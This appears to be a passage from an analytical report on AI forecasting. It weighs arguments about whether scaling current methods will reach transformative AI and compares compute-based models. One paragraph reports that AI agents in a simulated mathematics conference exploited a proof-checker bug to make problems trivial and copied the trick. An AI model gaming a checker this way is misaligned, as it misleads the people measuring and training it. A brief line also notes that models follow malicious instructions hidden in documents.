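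In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international panel of experts reviewed four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The panel considered all four plausible but did not say how likely each one is. Even a probability for a stall would be weak evidence about the probability that scaling current methods never reaches transformative AI. Progress could stall because the methods reach a fundamental limit, but also because investors leave or chips run short, and a stall that lasts until 2030 could end in 2035. The historical comparison is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Aircraft can fly faster, but doing so was not practical for most passengers. This is more like scaling stopping because nobody will pay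 for more than because the method fails.

### Running out of data

The most familiar argument for a limit to scaling is that developers are running out of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets nearly this large.

Training data might fall far short of what is needed. Under the scaling law behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach, using the approach's middle estimate of 2 × 10^34 FLOP would require about 7 × 10^17 tokens, roughly 70,000 times the amount of public text. All available video might add 10^15 to 10^16 tokens. Sensors in connected devices could provide 10^17 a year, but much of that data would teach a model very little.

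The gap is much smaller if better algorithms save data as well as compute. With an algorithmic gain of five orders of magnitude, the training run needs only 2 × 10^29 physical FLOP and, under the same law, roughly 10^15 tokens, which video could supply. But forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves, so the trend doesn't show whether the data requirement falls as fast.

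*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, argues that the shortage of training data could slow progress but probably need not stop it, mainly because developers can use compute to generate more data. A model produces many attempts at a problem, a search or a checker picks out the good ones, and the developer trains the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, starting from the rules alone.

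Training models on their own output works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. For strategic planning or forming scientific hypotheses, nobody has a reliable automatic checker, and models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output can get worse. Developers might train separate models to do the checking, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this idea is still largely theoretical. Scaling could therefore stop improving models at some kinds of work but not others. Whether that would prevent scaling from ever reaching transformative AI depends on whether mathematics, programming and AI research are enough to get there. Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's forecasting models suggest that automating AI research would get developers most of the way to transformative AI.

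### Learning slowly, and not learning on the job

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, often points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Companies have trained self-driving systems on millions of hours of data. He takes this difference as evidence that today's methods lack something basic. He wants researchers to build systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves, mostly by watching it, and use that model to plan.

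The usual reply is that a machine can learn slowly and still be useful. A driving system that needs a million hours of practice needs them only once, because the company can then copy it into every car. Simulators can also provide practice as fast as a developer can buy compute. In the compute models, slow learning raises the compute requirement but leaves it finite, and Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis already allows for a good deal of this slowness. Slow learning is a stronger objection for skills that nobody can simulate well, since more compute does not make a chemical reaction or a clinical trial run faster.

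LeCun's proposal to build learned world models also shows why it is hard to assign a sceptic a probability that current methods will fail. Genewein and colleagues describe such models as a major research direction and classify them as an evolution of today's methods. If that classification is right, LeCun could be right about the limits of language models while "current methods" still succeed.

AI systems also learn very little after release. A system can store notes, look things up and read a long context, but because developers fix its parameters at the end of training, it doesn't build up skill over a year at a company the way a new employee would. The Decoder lists this among the shortcomings the AAAI panel identified, along with weak long-term planning, poor causal reasoning and the lack of a structured memory of past events.

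Optimists largely accept that current methods have limits. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining, fine-tuning and longer reasoning, as developers practise them now, will not reach human-level AGI. They expect researchers to add the missing parts, such as much longer contexts, working memory and learning that continues after release, and they think some of these additions will be necessary. One difference between the OECD's second scenario, slower progress, and its third, continued progress, is that systems in the third can learn on the job to some extent by 2030.

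An argument that current systems lack an ability is weak evidence that the approach can never provide it, especially when thousands of researchers are working on the problem. But there is also little evidence for a confident forecast that someone will add the ability, apart from the field's record of fixing earlier problems. A forecaster who finds that record unconvincing has good reason to raise the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI above ten percent.

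### Concepts that nobody has written down

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. People derived concepts such as force from centuries of experience with the physical world, but language models receive these concepts ready-made in text and may only be able to recombine them. In their thought experiment, a developer trains a modern model on the usual number of tokens, all from text containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

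The intuition is plausible, but no human of the period could have done it either. It took two centuries of mathematics and experiments to get from Newton to Einstein, so a fair test would give the model laboratories and a long time. No one can run the experiment as described, because people before Newton left far less text than a modern model needs.

Even if the barrier is real, it is a weak reason to expect that scaling never reaches transformative AI. Genewein and colleagues say it might hold a single AI system at about human level. But millions of systems that had mastered every existing concept and worked faster than people could have an enormous effect on the economy without inventing new ones. The barrier would matter much more if transformative AI required scientific discoveries on the scale of relativity.

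The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI makes a related argument that a system cannot learn how to make decisions and act only by reading text or watching video. The chapter also says that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied systems with human-level abilities. The researchers see a need for a different kind of training, which a forecaster could include in either S(t) or G(t).

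### Errors that scale might not remove

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples. He expects them to keep making basic mistakes until researchers combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

Genewein and colleagues take several problems of this kind seriously. Language models state falsehoods confidently, partly because the text they learn from does not mark how certain each statement is. They also follow malicious instructions hidden in the documents they read, which may be unavoidable in a system that has learned to predict changeable text very well. If such faults come from training on large, fixed collections of data, a larger collection will not fix them. However, each of these problems has become less severe in newer models.

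Developers have also given models tools such as code interpreters, which carry out exact calculations. Marcus sees the resulting hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic program as support for his view. Someone who believes in scaling can see the same system as a scaled-up language model with a calculator, and would give a lower probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI.

The most direct obstacle on the list that Genewein and colleagues compiled is that large neural networks may be unable to reach AGI, even with every kind of further training and tool use. This is almost the definition of the never mass. They reply that research will continue and that AI systems short of AGI may help researchers find a replacement for these networks. That possibility raises G(t) but does not lower q.

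### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Scaling has not visibly stopped working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, METR's time horizon at 50 percent reliability rose from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025. At 80 percent reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026. The experts surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

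The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. The horizon is already just over three hours, so it needs less than one and a half doublings to reach eight. At the average pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2027. Unless growth soon slows sharply, the experts' date is too late, which is a reason to be cautious about their 80 percent estimate too.

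Test scores have risen even faster. On some of the hardest tests, the best systems went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct in little more than a year. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release, and Genewein and colleagues say that creating new ones fast enough has become a problem.

Genewein and colleagues also mention results outside benchmarks. These are an AI-assisted port of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and a proof by an OpenAI system that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The behaviour of these equations is one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a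 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of those problems by 2040. If the proof holds up and meets the prize's conditions, this happened about fourteen years before that date.

How much this should lower the probability that current methods never reach transformative AI depends on what a forecaster thinks a ceiling would look like. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave a 30 percent chance that current methods would hit a ceiling, equally likely to come at any of the 20 doublings between a seven-second task and one that takes a working year. METR put Mythos's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is 13 doublings above seven seconds. Passing those 13 doublings rules out 19.5 of the forecaster's 30 points and leaves 10.5 for the other seven. Dividing 10.5 by the 80.5 points of total probability that remain gives an updated probability of about 13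 percent.

If the same person had expected the limit to come from something that task length does not measure, such as the inability to build up skill on the job, the 30 percent would hardly change. The rise in horizons is strong evidence against the prediction that the systems would soon stop improving, but weak evidence against the prediction that they would keep improving at well-specified tasks and still lack something essential.

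Most of the striking results also come from work that a computer can check. A proof assistant can verify many of the new proofs, tests can show whether a ported program behaves as it did before, and running an attack shows whether it works. The data argument implied that progress would continue in these areas. A comparable run of successes in strategy, or in choosing which scientific questions to study, would be much better evidence that there is no ceiling.

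### The evidence on the other side

Reliability is improving more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Mythos's task horizon is at least 16 hours at 50 percent reliability but about 3 hours at 80 percent, so the higher standard shortens it by a factor of five or more. Many jobs need far better than 80 percent reliability. This is a reason to expect a delay, but it does not by itself establish a ceiling, because the horizon at 80 percent has also been growing.

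The evidence is less encouraging for real research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test of AI research engineering in which AI agents beat people when both had two hours and lost when both had eight. Even eight hours is short for research, and the test leaves out some of the hard parts, such as deciding what to aim for and waiting to learn whether an idea worked. The systems tested were older than Mythos, so the point at which people overtake AI has probably changed since, but no similar test covers months of work.

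High scores can also be misleading. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Developers need accurate checkers both to measure progress and to train systems by trial and error, and the more they optimise a system against a checker, the more of the checker's mistakes it will find. A shortage of good checkers could therefore limit how far scaling goes.

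The best recent evidence of a limit to pretraining is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued it even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. The laws forecast how well a model predicts text, and better prediction may not be worth what it costs. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million, and the next generation is expected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so developers could stop scaling long before the laws fail. That would lower S_max without changing the probability that the requirement is infinite.

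Apparent limits can also disappear. Language models were poor at adding large numbers, and larger models did only slightly better, until people prompted them to work step by step and performance jumped. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have suggested that the method could not handle addition. This is a small example, but it shows why a few years of flat results would not settle whether scaling can reach transformative AI.

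### Whether the new gains count as scaling

Much of the progress since 2024 came from training models with reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, every major general-purpose model now goes through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Genewein and colleagues say that such later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

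They define current methods fairly broadly. They count reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools, retrieval and even continual learning as evolutions of the current paradigm, because a large community already works on them with the largest models. A paradigm shift would be something like an entirely new architecture or a new way of optimising, and they consider such a shift nearly impossible to forecast.

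The choice changes the never mass enormously. Suppose a forecaster holds the following views about the route to transformative AI, and assumes that developers can afford whatever compute it takes:

- There is a 10 percent chance that pretraining on text would be enough.
- There is a 35 percent chance that it also takes the reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools in use in 2026.
- There is a 30 percent chance that it takes further evolutions, such as learning on the job.
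- There is a 15 percent chance that it takes a completely new method, which someone finds by 2100.
- There is a 10 percent chance that nothing works by 2100.

| What counts as a current method | Never mass, q | Chance of a new method by 2100 if current ones fail | Forecast for 2100 | Forecast for 2100 without new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 90% | 89% | 90% | 10% |
| Methods in use in 2026 | 55% | 82% | 90% | 45% |
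| Those methods and their evolutions | 25% | 60% | 90% | 75% |

The forecaster's beliefs and full forecast are the same in every row. In the last column, which uses a model like Cotra's where new methods have no chance before 2100, changing only the definition moves the result from 10 to 75 percent. A strict definition is reasonable only in a model with a realistic G(t).

The same evidence can therefore raise or lower q, depending on whether reinforcement learning counts as a current method. If it counts as new, the move away from pure pretraining suggests that the old method was running into trouble, so q should rise. G(t) should also rise, because researchers found a successor quickly. If reinforcement learning counts as current, developers overcame a weakness through ordinary improvement, and q should fall.

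Someone who takes the strict view still needs an estimate of G(t). Suppose important new training methods appear about once every seven years, roughly the time between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and reasoning models. If each has a one in ten chance of supplying what is missing, the chance that at least one does by 2100 is about two in three. The one in ten figure is a guess. If it is one in twenty instead, the chance falls to about 42 percent.

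Part of the recent speed was a one-time gain, which weakens the generous view. A developer who raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of the training budget to 50 percent multiplies the compute it gets by 50 without buying more chips. Reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as pretraining, so its compute can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Forecasters who treat the pace of 2025 and 2026 as the normal rate of algorithmic progress are assuming that another such gain will follow.

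If current methods include their evolutions, Cotra's range of 10 to 25 percent for the probability of never reaching transformative AI still seems reasonable. The lower end suits someone who thinks that success in checkable work will spread to other work, or that automating AI research is enough. The upper end suits someone who doubts that developers can find good ways to check open-ended work or make systems that learn on the job. A probability above 50 percent would mean expecting most of the additions that researchers are now working on to fail as well, and the AAAI respondents gave no opinion on that.

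## One forecast under each treatment: probability by 2050 and 2100

The published models use different milestones, requirements and supply curves, so their results don't show how much a forecast depends on its treatment of "never". To isolate that effect, suppose a forecaster varies only that treatment. They think transformative AI would take about 10^32 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and their uncertainty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, much like Barnett's personal distribution from 2023. For illustration, effective compute supply is 10^36 FLOP in 2050 and 10^38 in 2100.

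The probability that the requirement is x or less is then

F(x) = Φ((log₁₀ x − 32) / 3)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The 2050 supply is 1.33 standard deviations above the median, which covers 91 percent of the curve. The 2100 supply is two standard deviations above it and covers 98 percent.

| Treatment | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for "never" | 91% | 98% |
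| Never mass of 10% | 82% | 88% |
| Never mass of 25% | 68% | 73% |
| Never mass of 50% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% spread evenly from 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP | 82% | 88% |
| Upper half of the curve stretched to twice its width | 75% | 84% |
| Adequate algorithms as a separate condition (75% by 2050, 90% by 2100) | 68% | 88% |
| Never mass of 10%, with a 50% chance of a new method by 2100 | 84% | 93% |
| Rescaled to sum to one by 2100, whatever the never mass | 93% | 100% |

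The probability assigned to "never" hardly affects the median date until it gets close to one half. If that probability is 10 percent, the forecast passes 50 percent when supply is about 2.6 times the median requirement, and if it is 25 percent, when supply is about 20 times the requirement. If supply grows at a steady rate from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 10^36 in 2050, the forecast passes 50 percent in 2039 with nothing on "never", in 2040 with 10 percent and in 2042 with 25 percent. With 45 percent the date slips to 2050, and above about 49 percent it falls after 2100. At 50 percent there is no median date. It is therefore hard to tell from a median date whether the forecaster put 5 or 25 percent on "never", although the choice changes the forecast for 2100 by about 20 points.

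Treating algorithms as a separate condition gives the same result as a never mass of 25 percent in 2050 and 10 percent in 2100. The equivalent mass is lower in 2100 because researchers have more time to find adequate algorithms. In the row with a new method, there is a 50 percent chance of finding a replacement by 2100 if current methods fail, which recovers half of the 10 points. The 2050 figure is based on the same chance of finding one every year, which gives about 20 percent by then.

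New methods matter much more when the probability of "never" is high. With 50 percent on "never", the same chance of a replacement method raises the forecast from 45 to 56 percent by 2050 and from 49 to 74 percent by 2100, so the forecast has a median date again. Someone very pessimistic about scaling therefore has to think harder about new methods than someone only slightly pessimistic.

### Where the tail lies

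The bell curve has a median of 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, so it puts only 0.4 percent of its probability above 10^40 FLOP. Forecasters often group all requirements above that level into a catch-all category. A forecaster who wants to put 10 percent there has to add it by judgement.

The forecaster could instead widen the curve until the tail is large enough. Stretching the upper half to twice its width puts 9 percent above 10^40, close to the intended 10 percent. But it also moves probability from moderate requirements to large ones, so the 2050 forecast falls by 16 points, compared with 9 for a separate 10 percent tail. Making each doubling of the time horizon take more compute than the last has a similar effect in the AI Futures model. A forecaster might have good reason to expect this kind of difficulty, but that is a different belief from a 10 percent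 chance that the approach fails altogether, and it should be justified separately.

The position of a separate tail affects the forecast only once supply exceeds the tail's lower end. The table shows how much a 10 percent tail then adds to the forecast.

| Where the forecaster spreads the 10% | Points gained at supply of 10^38 | At 10^42 | At 10^45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^40 to 10^60 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
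| 10^40 to 10^50 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 10^40 to 10^44 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Never mass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper end of the range is usually a guess, but it determines how fast probability moves from the tail to arrival. Few people could say why they chose 10^60 rather than 10^50, yet that choice halves the gain. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to split the 10 percent. For example, a forecaster could put four percentage points on large finite requirements, with a stated range, and six on "never". They would then know which part should respond to news about compute.

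### What non-arrival would show

If supply passes a certain level and transformative AI has not arrived, the forecaster can rule out all the requirements below that level. The remaining probability has to sum to one, so the never mass grows:

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F(S)))

Here q is the original never mass, q′ is the updated one, and S is the supply that developers have reached.

| Original never mass | Supply passes 10^32 | Supply passes 10^36 | Supply passes 10^38 |
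|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 55% | 83% |
| 25% | 40% | 79% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

This update is small so far. If the largest training runs have used about 10^27 FLOP, ruling out every requirement up to that level raises a 10 percent probability of never reaching transformative AI to only 10.4 percent. Cotra made a similar correction when she trimmed the low end of her distributions, but she set the 10 percent by judgement instead of calculating how much the correction should raise it.

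The jump from 18 to 55 percent depends heavily on trusting the bell curve, and a forecaster might suspect that the curve is in the wrong place. Suppose they put 10 percent on "never", 60 percent on the original curve and 30 percent on a curve of the same width centred on 10^36 FLOP. If supply passes 10^36 without success, the probability of "never" rises to 33 percent instead of 55, because much of the remaining probability is now on the second curve. People who are unsure of their median should therefore be slower to become pessimistic about scaling.

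The formula should also use the compute that someone has put into a serious attempt, which could be several orders of magnitude less than the richest company could have bought.

### How much compute developers could reach

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest run should be above 10^27 FLOP by now if the trend has held. Developers often keep these figures private, so there may be larger runs that aren't publicly known.

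Plans for data centres give a rough check on the next few years. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have as much computing power as 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a training run that used 30 percent of the site's capacity for nine months would total about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 50 times Grok 4. In 2024 *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is about eight times larger, or three more doublings, so the estimate still looks reasonable but leaves little room for delay.

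Several things should slow this growth:

- **Longer runs.** Developers have increased training time by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, since better chips and algorithms appear while the run continues. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold.
- **A larger share of the world's chips.** The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training runs can grow faster than this only if developers put more of the world's chips into each one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. If one company's share doubled every year, it would own everything in about three years.
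- **Lead times.** Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result (the same article also mentions eight months). A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.
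- **Money.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or use savings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if revenue disappoints, companies may cut their investments sharply, leaving progress more dependent on algorithms.

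The lead-time argument assumes that investors want to see what each tenfold increase earns before they pay for the next. This seems realistic, since an unproven thousandfold expansion could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. But a government in a hurry might accept the risk, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Lead times mostly affect when transformative AI might arrive, so a five-year delay in the 2030s does little to a forecast for 2100.

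*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. At that rate, training compute would grow from 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 to between 6 × 10^32 and 9 × 10^33 physical FLOP in 2050. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies, algorithms would add four to five orders of magnitude between 2026 and 2050. Effective supply in 2050 would then be between 10^37 and 10^39 FLOP, at least ten times the figure in the worked example.

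An estimate from prices gives a similar amount of physical compute. A $500 million run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP gets 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If price-performance keeps improving by 1.35 times a year, a dollar will buy about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 2050. Cotra's spending cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP would be around $500 billion by then, enough for about 7 × 10^32 FLOP. Reaching the example's 10^36 would also require algorithms to become 1,500 times more efficient, which would take less than seven years if efficiency tripled every year.

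Power is the harder constraint. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and uses about 1.1 gigawatts. At that efficiency, a nine-month run of 7 × 10^32 FLOP would need about 150,000 gigawatts, roughly forty times the world's electricity use. If chips' energy efficiency improves by the same factor as their price, the run would need about 115 gigawatts. That is large but imaginable, at seven times the top of the 4 to 16 gigawatt range Epoch AI expects for the largest runs of 2030. If efficiency improves only a hundredfold, the run would need about 1,500 gigawatts, or about 40 percent of the world's current electricity use.

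A forecaster who doubts these improvements should lower S_max. If effective supply stalls at 10^34 FLOP, the example gives 75 percent in both 2050 and 2100 with no never mass, about the same as with plenty of compute and a never mass of 25 percent. With both the stall and the 25 percent never mass, it gives 56 percent. People who argue over a long-run forecast of 75 percent may therefore be disagreeing about compute supply or about whether current methods can reach transformative AI, and they need to check which.

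If supply instead reaches 10^39 FLOP by 2050, it could easily pass 10^40 before 2100. The position of a catch-all tail would then start to affect the 2100 forecast.

Forecasters have also made large errors about supply over short periods. Hadshar's version of Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' inputs, assumes that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost $35 million and that spending doubles every 8.4 years. These inputs imply a run of about 10^28 physical FLOP in 2050. A nine-month run at Meta's Hyperion site would exceed that in 2028, if Meta finishes the site on schedule and uses it for such a run.

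### The published models side by side

The table shows where doubt about current methods enters each model. The last column gives each model's probability for 2100 if its never mass were 10 percent and everything else were unchanged.

| Model | Milestone | Where the doubt goes | Explicit never mass | Forecast for 2100 | With a never mass of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | A separate case beyond all six hypotheses | 10% | 78% | 78% |
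| Davidson | Full automation of cognitive tasks | A small share beyond evolution's compute | 4%, which may include finite requirements | 89% | 83% |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Nowhere, since every requirement is finite | None | 91% | 82% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AGI at $25 an hour or less | A separate condition on algorithms | 15% without adequate algorithms by 2100 | 41% | 43% |
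| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Time horizons that take more compute to extend | None | Not published | Not available |

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI publish probabilities for 2100 that differ by up to 13 points. If all three used a never mass of 25 percent, they would give 65, 70 and 68 percent respectively, a range of five points. Some of this agreement is expected, because Davidson took most of his requirement distribution from Cotra. Still, most of the disagreement about 2100 comes from the never mass rather than from the detailed modelling of chips, spending and algorithms.

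For 2050, by contrast, most of the gap between the forecasts comes from the growth of compute supply and the size of the compute requirement if it is finite. Cotra's model gives 47 percent and Epoch AI's gives 85 percent. Adding a 10 percent probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI lowers Epoch AI's figure only to about 77 percent, which leaves a gap of about 30 points. Researchers can partly measure both supply and the requirement, so better data on compute can settle much of the argument about 2050 without bringing people closer on 2100.

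All five models treat progress as a growing supply of inputs approaching a requirement. None has a separate term for the discovery of a method that replaces scaling. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come closest, since their probability for adequate algorithms includes anything researchers invent before the deadline. Applying the same 50 percent chance of a new method by 2100 to the 10 percent probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI would raise the forecasts of Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI by five percentage points each.

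Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI also leave out wars, bans and similar interruptions. This omission explains much of the gap between their forecasts and the 41 percent from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders left out those interruptions and treated success on algorithms as certain, their product for 2100 would be 67 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from their requirement that the system be cheap to run.

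The AI Futures Project's row has gaps because its forecasters focus on the next decade or two. To get a figure for 2100, a forecaster would need to know how many simulations never reach the automated coder, then estimate the chance that progress stalls between that milestone and transformative AI.
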